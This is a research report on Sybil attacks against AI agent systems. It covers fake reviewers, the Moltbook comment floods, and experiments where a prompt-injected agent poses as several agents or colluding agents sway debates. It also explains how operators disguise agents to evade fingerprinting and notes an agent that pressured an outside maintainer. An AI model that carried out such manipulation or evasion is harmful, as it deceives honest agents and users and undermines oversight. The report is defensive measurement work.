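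On Base, 770 reviews cite a payment, and the researchers matched 668 of them to actual transfers into one escrow account. Flagged reviewers wrote 713 of the 770, so at least 611 of the matched reviews came from flagged reviewers. These reviewers may be honest customers who share a funder, or false identities whose operator paid its own agents and got most of the money back. Payment records can't distinguish the two cases, because they don't show whether the payer and the recipient have different controllers.

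The method also misses some groups. The most regular group the researchers describe on Base has 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts then did nothing more. One operator had funded all 80 through a smart contract, and the method excludes contracts as funders. The researchers linked the accounts only by tracing who had triggered the contract. Any attacker could evade the method in the same way, or by withdrawing money separately from several exchanges.

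The figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of false reviewers. According to the study's summary, the flagged reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior", but in the description of the method a group is only a "candidate coordinated campaign". The second wording is more cautious and fits the evidence better. *AgentValve* (2026), a later paper on payments between agents, uses it when reporting the study's results.

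False positives would do more harm if the registry acted on them. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting each funder's influence. Without an exception for exchanges, this limit could leave thousands of unrelated customers of one exchange sharing the influence of a single reviewer.

### Moltbook's 17,000 owners

*Hacking Moltbook*, by the cybersecurity company Wiz, reports that Moltbook's database listed about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million registered agents, or one owner for every 88 agents. Wiz researchers found that anyone could read and change the database, and they alerted the site's maintainer on 31 January 2026. Moltbook did not limit the rate of registration, so a simple loop could create millions of agents. The site also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

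Fortune (2026) reported the finding as 17,000 humans behind the accounts, but the average of 88 agents per person does not show how many a typical owner had. Under the sign-up instructions, which appear in a post by the software developer Simon Willison, the agent registered first and sent its owner a link, and the owner then claimed it by posting on Twitter (now X). An agent could therefore exist before anyone claimed it, and Wiz does not report how many of the 1.5 million had an owner. If each of the 17,000 owners had claimed one agent, nearly 1.5 million would have had no recorded owner, and a handful of people could have created them all by running scripts in a loop.

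### Four accounts and a 12-second gap

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts had written 131,399 of 405,707 comments, or 32.4%. Almost all of these comments appeared on one day, 5 February. On 877 posts, at least two of the four accounts commented, a median of 12 seconds apart. Li concluded that one person ran all four accounts with a script that worked through a list of posts.

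Fast replies are normal on Moltbook, which weakens this evidence a little. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 16 seconds between a post and its first comment. Separate programs that watch for new posts would often comment within seconds of each other. But the four accounts took about 12 minutes on average to reach a new post, so a race to be first does not easily explain the short gaps between their comments, and a shared script remains the most likely explanation.

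The text of the comments, however, counts against a single operator, as Li acknowledges. If one operator had used one template, the comments should have been unusually alike. Li found that they were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, with an average similarity of 0.157 compared with 0.258. This evidence is weak, because a language model can easily vary its wording.

The 32.4% is a share of the comments that Li collected and may be far from the share of all comments. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.7 million comments up to 9 March, including 2.2 million on a single day between 4 and 6 February. That day alone had about five times as many comments as Li's entire dataset. In the archive that Zhang and colleagues used, the same four accounts wrote 28% of the comments, and the busiest was WinWard rather than EnronEnjoyer, the busiest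 in Li's data. Each archive is a partial sample, so none gives a reliable share for the whole site.

The flood also depended much more on the volume per account than on false identities. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook's instructions on 31 January set a limit of 100 comments a day per account, yet the four accounts averaged nearly 30,000 each on 5 February. If the site had enforced the limit, the same output would have required 1,182 accounts. The flood would then have been a large Sybil attack, but still an easy one, since registering an agent took a single request.

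Researchers also disagree about what irregular timing means. Li treats it as a sign that a person is prompting the agent, and so classes 54.8% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as under human influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest agents still active at the end of their study, and attribute it to scripts that post in rapid bursts and then pause.

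### Duplicate posts, shared hours and numbered names

Zhang and colleagues looked for coordination among 27,270 agents that were active between 28 January and 5 February. They searched for four signs:

- Several agents post exactly the same text.
- Two agents are active in mostly the same ten-minute periods.
- Agents have the same name with different numbers.
- An agent replies to its own posts.

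At least one sign of coordination appeared in 3,734 agents (13.7%). The clearest pair of agents was active together in 61 of 64 periods, and the most repeated name had 141 numbered versions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nearly one in seven agents belonged to a coordinated campaign.

That conclusion is too strong, partly because an agent that replies to itself has not used a second identity. The researchers found 1,183 such agents. If none of them showed any other sign of Sybil behaviour, excluding them would reduce the total to 2,551, or 9.4%.

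Duplicate text can also have an innocent cause. The largest operation in the study consisted of one message that 136 agents posted 2,411 times. The message was a command for creating a cryptocurrency token, and anyone who wanted the token would have had to send nearly the same text. The agents may have had a single operator or 136 separate owners who followed the same instructions. Numbered names are better evidence of a single operator, but a firm that openly labels its agents this way is not hiding that they belong together.

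*When Agents Talk* (2026), by 10a Labs, describes two spam campaigns that reached about 5,000 posts in one minute. This speed is strong evidence of automation, but not of how many people were behind the posts. Moltbook asked agents to solve a CAPTCHA before posting, but a language model could solve it.

### One agent per handle

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook had no bot farms and no operators who coordinated several agents, which seems to contradict all the findings above. They examined 106,916 X accounts that owners had linked to their agents, and all but eight (99.99%) had exactly one agent.

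The data do not support such a broad conclusion, because one person can have many X accounts. Of the linked accounts, 71.1% had a default picture and no biography, and the median account had no followers. Accounts that owners opened just to claim an agent would look like this, but so would accounts created or bought in bulk. At the Cambridge index's average price of ten cents each, phone verifications for 1,000 X accounts would cost about $100.

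The Moltbook studies also counted different things at different times.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Sign of common control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz | Late January | All registered agents | An owner's record in the database | One owner per 88 agents |
| Li | Two weeks from late January | Comments in one collection | Gaps of seconds between comments | Four accounts wrote 32.4% |
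| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January to 5 February | Active agents | Matching text, hours or names, and self-replies | 13.7% showed a sign |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | X accounts linked to agents | The same X account | 99.99% had one agent |

These results can all be true at once. Suppose one operator registered 1,000 agents in a loop and never claimed them. The operator then claimed ten more through ten new X accounts and had those ten agents post in different words at different hours. Wiz would count all 1,010 agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues would find ten owners with one agent each, and Zhang and colleagues would probably find nothing suspicious.

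Much of the population that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied also did not exist when Wiz saw the database. Moltbook went offline on 1 February because of the security flaw, and every agent had to log in again when it returned two days later. Many of the early agents may never have come back. In the period that the study examined after a rule change on 8 February, 68,629 new agents appeared.

### How much depends on the sign

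Even within one data set, the result can change with the number of signs of coordination required. Zhang and colleagues count 3,734 agents (13.7%) with at least one sign but only 20 (less than 0.1%) with three or more. The stricter rule should flag fewer innocent owners, but it would also miss any operator who avoided two or three of the signs.

These detection methods are easy to avoid. A script can add random delays and choose unrelated names, a language model can reword each post, and separate withdrawals from different exchanges can hide a common funder. The methods therefore work best against careless operators, and a fall in the measured rate could mean either fewer attacks or more careful attackers.

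None of the studies could check its results against ground truth. Wiz came closest, because it saw the site's private records. But those records identified owners by email address and X handle, and one person can have many of each.

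## Experiments on false agents and on linking agents by behaviour

An experimenter who creates the false agents knows exactly which ones share a controller. Experiments can therefore address two questions that public records leave open: how much influence each extra false agent adds (the influence function), and whether agents with one controller behave alike enough for a defender to link them. In a vote, the operator's rules set the influence function, but when agents discuss a question or copy one another, researchers have to measure it by varying the number of false agents and recording how often the attacker gets the outcome it wants.

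### One agent that speaks as several

In a multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. Cui and Du (2025), in *MAD-SPEAR*, used groups of four agents built from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and moonshot-v1-32k. They took over one agent through prompt injection and made its messages look as if they came from several agents supporting the same wrong answer. The attacker did not need to register new identities, because the other agents took the invented agents for real participants.

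On two sets of maths problems that the group had answered perfectly, accuracy fell by an average of 57 percentage points, reaching 27% on the harder set. On a set of questions about logical fallacies, it fell from 87% to 47%. An older attack, which told the same agent to keep repeating its last action, lowered accuracy on the maths problems by only 7 points. Enlarging the group to six agents, still with one under attack, did not weaken the effect.

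These numbers are rough. Most of the scores are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 questions per set, so one question moves a score by almost 7 points. The compromised agent also ran the stronger model, and four agents that all ran the weaker one averaged 60% on the maths problems without any attack. Part of the drop may therefore come from losing the best participant. Because the invented voices claimed high confidence and special authority, the study cannot separate the effect of their number from that of their supposed status.

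A marketplace could block this version by labelling every message with the account that sent it. Cui and Du expect ordinary Sybil attacks to do less damage in a debate, because each agent reads a fixed number of responses and the false ones must compete with honest ones for those places.

### Colluders in a debate of five

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of corrupt agents. Five agents running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, debated 100 questions, and an orchestrator (another copy of the model) read their final answers and chose the group's answer. The table gives the share of questions that the group answered correctly without an attack but wrongly with one.

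| Corrupt agents out of five | All push the same wrong answer | Each picks its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 28.3% | 11.3% |

The attack's success depended much less on the number of colluders than it would have if the orchestrator had only counted answers, because the orchestrator also looked at the evidence. With counting alone, three colluders out of five would have won every time, and one would rarely have mattered. In a related test, the researchers planted forged documents in the files of three agents. All three gave the forged answer, but the orchestrator sided with the other two.

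The percentages imply that the group had answered only about 53 of the 100 questions correctly, so the first column stands for 8, 9 and 15 changed answers. With samples this small, the true rate could be from 8% to 27% for one corrupt agent and from 18% to 42% for three. The first row also suggests noise, because its two columns differ by a factor of two even though a single corrupt agent has nobody to collude with. The rise from two corrupt agents to three could be a real change in slope or partly chance.

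Honest agents almost never changed their answers. At most 3.3% of those that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. This is hard to reconcile with the strong conformity that Cui and Du describe. Cui and Du ran longer debates, but Liu and colleagues found that extra rounds made little difference. The invented authority in the earlier attack and the choice of models are more likely explanations. With three colluders, the attack changed 6.9% of answers (about four questions) when every agent ran GPT-5 and 3.3% (about two) when every agent ran GPT-6 Astra.

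Each false debater therefore seems to have less influence on newer models, at least for questions where an agent can check the evidence. But when the researchers corrupted the orchestrator, every answer changed, so an attacker who could take over that one agent would not need any others.

### Conventions that tip

Agents have less to check when the group is settling on a convention, such as a shared name for something. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents from a group of 24 or more and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. After the group had agreed on a name, the researchers added "committed" agents that always used a different name. Everyone switched to that name when the number of committed agents was above a critical level,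 but with fewer the group settled into a mixture of the two names.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) report in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that the critical share ranges from 2% to 67% depending on the model, compared with 25% in an experiment on people. They extended the work to networks of 10,000 simulated agents. Calling a language model for every move would have cost too much, so they drew the agents' moves from the records of an earlier study by some of the same researchers. These records give the probability that each of four models chooses each name, given every possible set of memories. They defined the critical share as the smallest share that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs.

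The committed agents' position in the network made a large difference. In the most uneven network, the median critical share was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when the researchers placed them at random and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. By the Sybil threshold formula, an attacker facing 1,000 honest agents would need 31, 191 or 539 false agents, respectively.

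The highest figure is the most relevant one for an attacker who can only register new agents, because those agents would probably start with few connections. An attacker who can hijack popular agents might need far fewer agents. But results varied widely around these medians. Some conventions broke down without any committed agents, while others survived until at least 95% of the population had committed to the alternative. The simulated agents also had only two names to choose from and no reason to distrust anyone.

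### Why influence can jump

A simple model explains how a few extra agents can make so much difference. Suppose a network has 1,000 honest agents, and each of them repeatedly adopts the majority view among three members picked at random. False agents never change their view. If a share x of the whole group currently supports the attacker, the chance that at least two of the three picked members do so is

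3x² − 2x³.

Every honest agent that switches raises x, which makes the next switch more likely. If false agents make up a share p of the group, the support for the attacker after each round is

p + (1 − p)(3x² − 2x³).

This process stops early with fewer than 125 false agents (one for every eight honest agents), but with more it continues until every agent has switched.

| False agents | Cost at $2 each | Honest agents that end up supporting the attacker |
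|---|---|---|
| 50 | $100 | 9 |
| 100 | $200 | 52 |
| 124 | $248 | 132 |
| 126 | $252 | 1,000 |

An attacker with 50 false agents spends about $11 for each honest agent they sway, but with 126 the cost falls to 25 cents. A defender who tested the network with 50 and assumed that influence grows in proportion to the number of false agents would conclude that swaying everyone takes more than 5,000. Whether a defence works also depends on how many false agents there are. Removing 30 would save this network from an attack by 150 but achieve nothing against 200.

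Real agents follow more complicated rules, and whether influence jumps depends on those rules. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated a group of five to ten agents that called one another repeatedly to climb a ranking. They gained the most under a ranking based on usage alone and much less under one that also took competence into account. However, the simulation made the false agents slightly slower and riskier than average. The second ranking could detect this difference, but copies of a capable agent would not show it.

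### Fortytwo's break-even claim

Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe a network in which many AI models answer the same request and rank one another's answers. When they made up to 30% of the participants rank at random or with hostile intent, accuracy declined gradually and stayed above 70%. They also simulated whether it would pay to join under several identities. An attacker with k identities has three costs:

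- **Entry:** k × the cost of one test question × the number of tests a newcomer must pass.
- **Operation:** k × the cost of answering one request × the number of rounds.
- **Penalties:** k × the starting reputation × the share lost when caught × the fraction of rounds in which the network detects collusion.

The network pays participants according to their reputation. For each pair of the attacker's identities, the payment formula multiplies income by e^(−λc), where c is how often one ranks the other in the top half and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Larin and colleagues report that when λ was above 10 and entry cost far more than operation, no simulated attack with more than one identity was profitable, even with perfect coordination.

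The choice of λ almost guarantees this result. Two honest strangers would rank each other in the top half about half of the time. With λ at 10, such a pair would keep e^(−5), or 0.7%, of its income. The formula therefore makes a second identity nearly worthless whether or not it colludes.

The paper's rule for detecting collusion is much milder, because it applies a penalty only when c exceeds about 1.2 times the rate expected by chance. In a network of 35 participants, the size used in the paper's main tests, the expected rate is 51% and the penalty starts at 62%. Two identities that always favour each other would keep 2% of their weight, but two that do so 61% of the time would keep all of it. The break-even result may therefore not hold against an attacker that keeps its favouritism below the threshold.

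The condition on entry costs also weakens over time, because an attacker pays for entry once but for operation in every round. Suppose a newcomer must pass 1,000 tests, each test costs as much as answering one request, and an identity answers one request per round. Entry then costs 100 times as much as ten rounds of operation, but the same as 1,000 rounds. The cost formulas rise in proportion to k, so they leave out any saving from running several identities on one server. The penalties are measured in reputation, so adding them to computing costs requires assuming what reputation is worth.

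A strong penalty can also hurt honest participants. If a model's answers deserve a place in the top half 80% of the time, honest rankings would push c to 80%, and the model would lose 84% of its weight at λ = 10. Many honest participants running the same good model could look like a conspiracy.

### Recognising the model behind an agent

The studies of ERC-8004 and Moltbook inferred common control from signs such as shared funders and matching text. An agent's way of working might be another sign. Two fingerprinting studies from 2026 had reliable ground truth, but they tested whether behaviour reveals which model runs an agent, not who controls it.

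In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon while a script on the page recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and pauses. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models six small programming tasks and recorded, for example, whether each model tested its own changes and how it reacted to a failed test. In both studies, a classifier compared new sessions with earlier ones from known models.

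| | Browser agents, Lugoloobi and colleagues | Coding agents, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate models | 14 | 24 |
| Result for known models | Average F1 of 0.75, ranging from 0.45 to 0.96 for single models | 91% to 99% correct |
| Result of random guessing | About 0.07 | About 4% |
| Result for unknown models | Better than chance for most models, worse for a few | Wrongly accepted as a known model 12% to 15% of the time |

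The F1 score combines the share of a model's sessions that the classifier finds with the share of its attributions that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The browser classifier needed a fairly long visit to score well, averaging 0.27 after ten recorded actions and 0.72 after 100.

Both results depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on one browser harness and tested it on another, the score fell almost to chance. Training on both harnesses raised it to between 0.74 and 0.81. Wang and colleagues built separate references for each of their three harnesses. They designed their method for customers who want to check that a provider is running the model it advertises, so the tester controls the harness and chooses the tasks. A marketplace usually controls neither, and an attacker could write its own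 harness.

### Disguise and imitation

An operator can also disguise an agent. Adding random pauses between actions greatly weakened the browser classifier, which had relied most on timing. Telling every model to follow the same browsing procedure reduced the classifier's score on one shopping task from 0.92 to 0.44. In both cases, retraining on disguised sessions restored most or all of the accuracy, because the models still differed in where they clicked and which links they followed. But retraining helps only if the defender can collect labelled examples of the current disguise, and the operator can then change the disguise again.

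Wang and colleagues tested their method against instructions that suppressed or changed a model's statements about its identity. In this smaller test, with six models, accuracy stayed at 100% on one harness and fell from 97% to 92% on another. They did not test it against imitation of a particular model, which is a harder test than hiding. They cite *GhostPrint*, which found that a provider can tune a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. If imitation works on agents, an attacker could spread 500 reviewers over several apparent models, or make them resemble an honest competitor's agents.

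### The same model does not mean the same controller

Even a perfect model fingerprint would not reveal who controls an agent, because thousands of unrelated people use the same popular model. The operator of a "Sybil swarm" like the one in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* could also choose a different model for each identity.

The effect on honest users is easy to calculate. Suppose a marketplace has 9,500 honest agents and 500 false ones controlled by one party. An investigation finds that the false agents all run model X, so the marketplace flags every agent that appears to run it. Its classifier recognises 95% of the agents that run X and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These error rates are invented and are better than most published results.

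If a fifth of the honest agents use X, the classifier flags 95% of those 1,900 agents, or 1,805. It also flags 1% of the other 7,600, or 76. In total, it flags 1,881 honest agents and 475 false ones. The table repeats the calculation for less popular models.

| Share of honest agents on model X | Honest agents flagged | False agents flagged | Honest share of all flagged agents | Honest agents a perfect classifier would flag |
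|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,881 | 475 | 80% | 1,900 |
| 2% | 274 | 475 | 37% | 190 |
| 0.2% | 113 | 475 | 19% | 19 |

When X is popular, a better classifier does not help, because most of the flagged honest agents also run X. The method is useful against an attacker who uses an unusual model, but an attacker who knows about the check can choose a common one.

A marketplace would do better to look for traces of the operator's own choices, such as the agent's instructions, tools and schedule. The browser results suggest this may work. If changing the harness or the prompt alters behaviour enough to defeat a model classifier, then the set-up leaves its own trace. But a set-up identifies an operator only if no other operator uses it, and many rely on the same products and templates.

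Comparing agents in pairs also creates many chances for error. Suppose a test of common control detects 90% of pairs that share a controller and wrongly links only 0.1% of pairs that do not. In the same marketplace, each honest agent is compared with 9,999 others and wrongly linked to about ten of them on average. Almost every honest agent would have at least one wrong link, so a rule that banned every linked agent would ban nearly everyone in the marketplace.

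Each of the attacker's agents, however, would have about 449 links to the others. If the marketplace acted only on agents with at least 100 links, it would catch the attacker and spare nearly everyone else, as long as the test's errors were independent. The errors would not be independent if 300 customers had bought the same translation agent and left its settings unchanged. The test could link most of those customers' agents to one another, and the marketplace would then act on them too.

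## The studies a research programme would need

Researchers have data on the price of phone verifications, on influence in small debates, and on detecting models rather than controllers, but nobody has measured price, influence and detection for one agent system. Several groups have published research agendas on agent identity and security, but they mostly propose new defences. Few of their proposals are for measurements that would show whether a defence makes an attack unaffordable.

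### What the published agendas ask for

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker in the most detail. It classifies attackers by the source of their intent (a person's instructions, an agent's own learned behaviour or a mixture), by how independently they act, by their position in the network of agents and by how far their actions spread. The classification does not include the attacker's budget.

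Otsuka and colleagues identify five gaps: verifying what an agent intends, tracing chains of delegation, protecting identities from hijacking and copying, monitoring agents, and running all these checks at scale. To protect identities, they call for "lightweight" Sybil resistance that does not need a full personhood check. On scale, they want to know what it costs to verify large fleets of agents, which is a cost to the defender rather than the attacker.

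Xia and colleagues come closest to providing a test of success. Their formal model sets two pass-or-fail conditions, that every agent identity is unique and that AI voters hold no more than a fixed share of voting power. They do not estimate what it would cost an attacker to violate either condition.

| Agenda | Request on Sybil attacks | Attacker budget | Cost method | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
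| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | Better attribution, and benchmarks in which attackers adapt | No | No | Names qualities to score, without a pass mark |
| Otsuka and colleagues | Credentials tied to one running copy; light Sybil resistance | No | For the defender only | No |
| Xia and colleagues | A definition of uniqueness for agents, and registration without a single registrar | No | No | Unique identities; a cap on AI voting power |
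| *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | Shared identity services and Sybil-resistant reputation | No | No | No |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats the problem largely as one of coordination. Technical standards for agent credentials exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. The paper compares this with web encryption, which became near-universal after Let's Encrypt began to issue free certificates. It also points out that language models tend to give praise too much weight when they summarise feedback, so a reputation system could mislead users even without false identities.

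*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on agents inside companies. The initial phase leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, the agents most likely to take part in a Sybil attack. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the proposal, and the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), still invites comments.

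The OpenID Foundation, an industry body that maintains login standards, focuses on delegation. Under its proposals, as Otsuka and colleagues describe them, an agent would carry a token that names both the agent and the user it acts for. This would help a marketplace trace an agent to its user, but would not establish that two users are distinct.

The five studies below are this report's own synthesis. They use ideas from these agendas, but none of the agendas proposes them in this form.

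### A shared definition of the attacker

The first study would test whether different teams get the same answer when they use the same definition. The security game set out earlier, with its budget, deadline and winning condition, could serve as a first draft of that definition. Several teams would work separately on the same ten published cases, such as the comment flood on Moltbook and the reviews in the ERC-8004 registry. For each case, they would fill in the definition from the public record and calculate the cheapest successful attack.

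The outcome measures are how often the teams agree that a given budget is enough, and the ratio between their highest and lowest cost estimates. Teams that helped to write the definition may share unwritten assumptions, so at least half should be new to it. The favoured view is that one definition can cover votes, ratings and discussions. It would count against this view if teams that entered the same values got costs that differed by more than a factor of three, or if the definition could not express some of the cases.

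The definition needs separate winning conditions for a Sybil swarm and for the impersonation of a single registered agent, because a signature check can stop impersonation but not a swarm. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* puts both attacks in the same threat category.

Another question is how many attackers there are. Security researchers usually assume that one adversary directs every compromised participant, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that a similar assumption may suit agents. This assumption is cautious but can exaggerate the danger. If ten sellers each run 50 false reviewers in a marketplace with 1,000 honest ones, together they control a third of the votes, but each seller promotes a different product. The definition should therefore state whether separate attackers want the same result.

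### A matched catalogue of prices

Current price data mix different years, platforms and quantities. A matched catalogue would compare the cost of each kind of credential in the same week, per agent still active 30 days later.

Researchers would buy 1, 10 and 100 units of each credential, including phone numbers, cloud accounts, company registrations and attested devices. They would register agents on systems whose operators had agreed to the test, adding agents to each credential until the system refused. For each purchase they would record the price, any refund, the share of attempts that succeeded, the number of agents allowed per credential and the number that stayed registered. With 100 attempts and a success rate near 50%, the estimated rate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points, and halving that error would take 400 attempts.

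Studies of personhood credentials need a different design, because buying real ones would encourage people to sell them. Researchers could give volunteers test credentials that bring a benefit worth $20 a month, which the volunteers lose if the issuer catches them lending. People paid to act as borrowers would then offer the volunteers various prices to use their credentials. Some volunteers may lend readily, since NIST's *Back to the Future* reports that it has quickly become common for people to give agents their login details.

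Volunteers may guard a test credential less carefully than a real one. Vendors could treat a small, unknown buyer worse than a regular customer, and a platform might change its checks during the study. Buying through several accounts and repeating the purchases in other months would reveal some of these problems.

Under most cost models, sharing should make the hundredth identity much cheaper than the first. That would be wrong if group bans removed shared accounts so quickly that each surviving identity cost as much with 100 identities as with one.

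### Influence curves for common tasks

An influence curve shows how an attacker's chance of success changes with the number of false agents. To draw one, researchers could take 100 honest agents and add 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 35 or 50 false ones. They would repeat this for four tasks: rating a seller, voting, answering a question after discussion, and settling on a convention. With 400 runs for each combination, the experiment needs 12,800 runs, and testing two network positions and two mixtures of models would raise this to 51,200. Researchers could reduce the total by starting with a few runs for each combination and then concentrating on the range where the curve is steep.

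The number of agents is easy to confuse with the amount of evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no method can always distinguish copies from independent observers from their reports alone. Two observers may independently write the same sentence, and one observation may be repeated in very different words. Experimenters therefore have to control how many independent observations the group has. In one condition, 20 agents could each test a translation service. In another, one agent would test it and 19 would restate the result. If the honest agents found both groups equally convincing, they would be responding to the number of agents rather than the evidence.

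A further condition would compare one agent posting 20 messages with 20 agents posting one each. If both had the same effect, that would count against the whole approach of restricting identities, because it would not help unless the marketplace also limited messages. If influence rose in a straight line with the number of agents, that would count against the narrower view that influence jumps at a threshold.

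Curves for agents may not apply to people who read agents' reviews. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite experiments in which people treated related pieces of information as independent and gave repeated information too much weight. Tasks with a human decision-maker need their own curves. All the curves will date quickly because newer models seem harder to sway. Each curve therefore needs a list of model versions and a plan for repeating the measurements.

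### Detection with known controllers

A detection study needs a population in which a referee knows who controls every agent. Researchers could recruit several hundred operators to run 1 to 20 agents each in a test marketplace for a month. Red teams, paid to play the attacker, would add hidden groups of agents on a fixed budget. The detection teams would have only the data available to an ordinary marketplace.

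The main outcome is the share of false agents that a detector finds while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of honest operators. Measuring this requires many honest operators. If a detector flags none of 200, its true rate of wrongful flags could still be as high as 1.5%, and ruling out a rate above 0.5% takes about 600. The detection teams must also train and test on different operators, because a detector could otherwise score well by memorising the habits of operators it has already seen.

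The honest group should include operators who look suspicious, such as 50 customers of one product who left its settings unchanged. The red teams should choose where to join the network. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues in which attacks at the edge of a network defeated one common family of graph-based defences. After the first month, the detection teams would disclose their methods and the red teams would try again.

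Most people who work on detection expect agents with one controller to share recognisable traces. The study would undermine that expectation if detectors linked unrelated customers of the same product as often as they linked agents with the same controller. If the detectors performed well, the result would be harder to interpret, because volunteers may be unusually easy to tell apart and hired red teams may be less inventive than real attackers. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also warn that some coordination may look harmless even to an observer who can read every message.

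### The cost to honest users

To measure the burden on honest users, a marketplace could randomly assign new customers to a phone check, a deposit, a monthly fee, a personhood check or none of these. Researchers would record how many customers signed up, and how much money and time it took them. The group with no requirement would show how many customers leave for unrelated reasons.

The study should also follow the people who are refused. Otsuka and colleagues argue that strict credential rules push legitimate users towards unsanctioned systems that nobody monitors. They also expect such rules to favour organisations with the staff to manage credentials, whether or not those organisations are more trustworthy. An overall admission rate can hide these exclusions, since a marketplace that admits 59% of a group making up a tenth of its customers, and 99% of everyone else, still admits 95% overall.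 The study should therefore report separate figures for people without official documents, small firms and operators of open-source agents. Volunteers will probably have documents already, so researchers would have to recruit some of these groups deliberately.

Privacy needs a separate study. Zero-knowledge proofs hide what a credential contains, but Otsuka and colleagues note that the proofs do not hide when an agent sought verification or from whom. Researchers could give an analyst verification logs from several services and measure how many agents the analyst correctly links to the same principal.

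Supporters of identity checks hope to find one that deters attackers without shutting out any sizeable group. They would have to give up that hope for a marketplace if every check strong enough to make the attack unprofitable also refused more than, say, 5% of some group.

### Consent and disclosure

In AISI's cybersecurity test, an agent with internet access put pressure on an outside software maintainer. Tests of Sybil attacks could also harm bystanders. Researchers should therefore get the operator's written permission, limit the number of false agents and keep those agents' votes and reviews away from real customers. Nobody should lose an account or a deposit because an experimental detector flagged them.

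If the operator's detection staff need to stay unaware of which accounts are false, the researchers can combine the list of false accounts with a random number and give the operator a hash of the result before the test begins. When the researchers reveal the list and the number afterwards, the operator can check that nobody has changed the list. An employee outside the detection staff should hold the list in case someone has to stop the test early.

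On a public blockchain, no operator can consent to an attack on behalf of everyone, and a false review would stay in the public record. Researchers can instead copy the ERC-8004 registry to a private test network and attack the copy.

Buying credentials raises a different problem, because the money may go to vendors who supply criminals. Researchers should buy only as many as they need to reach the required precision. They should report weaknesses to the operator and allow time for repairs before publishing. The paper can give prices and success rates by type of credential but leave out vendors' names and working scripts. Other researchers could obtain those under the same rules.

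### From five studies to one estimate

Researchers have to define the attacker first, because that definition determines what the other studies measure. The price and influence studies can then run at the same time. The detection study uses the prices to set the red teams' budgets and measures how many purchased identities survive, which researchers can then use to correct the prices. The study of honest users should test the same checks as the price and detection studies, so that a marketplace can compare the burden each check puts on honest users with the amount it adds to the cost of attack.

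Xia and colleagues also think that nobody can cap the voting power of AI agents until someone solves the problem of unique identities. That is true of enforcing a cap, but work on measuring the cost of an attack can start now.

A short example shows why the combined result should be a range. Suppose 1,000 honest agents discuss a marketplace's rules and an attacker wants to sway the outcome. Credentials cost $20 each, and every rejected registration uses up a place on a credential. If the attacker needs g false agents, a share p of attempts succeed and each credential has m places, the cost is about

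$20 × g/(p × m).

The best guesses are 200 agents, a 50% success rate and ten places, which give a cost of $800. The table shows how the cost changes when one input changes and the others stay at their best guesses. All the values are invented.

| Input | Range | Best guess | Cost of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of registration | 40% to 62.5% | 50% | $640 to $1,000 |
| Places per credential | 5 to 20 | 10 | $400 to $1,600 |
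| False agents needed | 100 to 400 | 200 | $400 to $1,600 |

The cost is $160 if all three inputs are at the ends of their ranges that favour the attacker, and $4,000 if all three are at the ends that favour the defender. Both extremes are unlikely. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and log-normal, so each input is as likely to be too high by a given ratio as too low. The 90% range for the total is then about $290 to $2,190.

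If swaying the decision is worth $600 to the attacker, the single estimate of $800 suggests that the attack would lose money, but under the same assumptions there is about a one in three chance that it costs less than $600. The two errors may also be related, because a strict marketplace would probably reject more agents and allow less sharing. If they always moved together, the range would widen to about $250 to $2,500.

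The calculation also shows that the next study to pay for is one that measures how many false agents the attacker needs. Knowing that number exactly would narrow the original range to between $390 and $1,660, whereas knowing the exact success rate would narrow it only to between $300 and $2,130.

A published estimate could then take the following form.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System and date | Rules discussion among 1,000 honest agents, December 2026 |
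| Attacker | One controller; buys credentials; no corrupt issuers or hijacked agents |
| Winning condition | The group adopts the attacker's proposal in at least half of the test runs |
| False agents needed | 100 to 400 |
| Cost of attack | $290 to $2,190 (90% range); best guess $800 |
| Related errors | $250 to $2,500 if strict checks also limit sharing |
| Honest users admitted | 96% overall; 88% in the worst-affected group |
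| Not included | Running costs, and removal of agents after admission |
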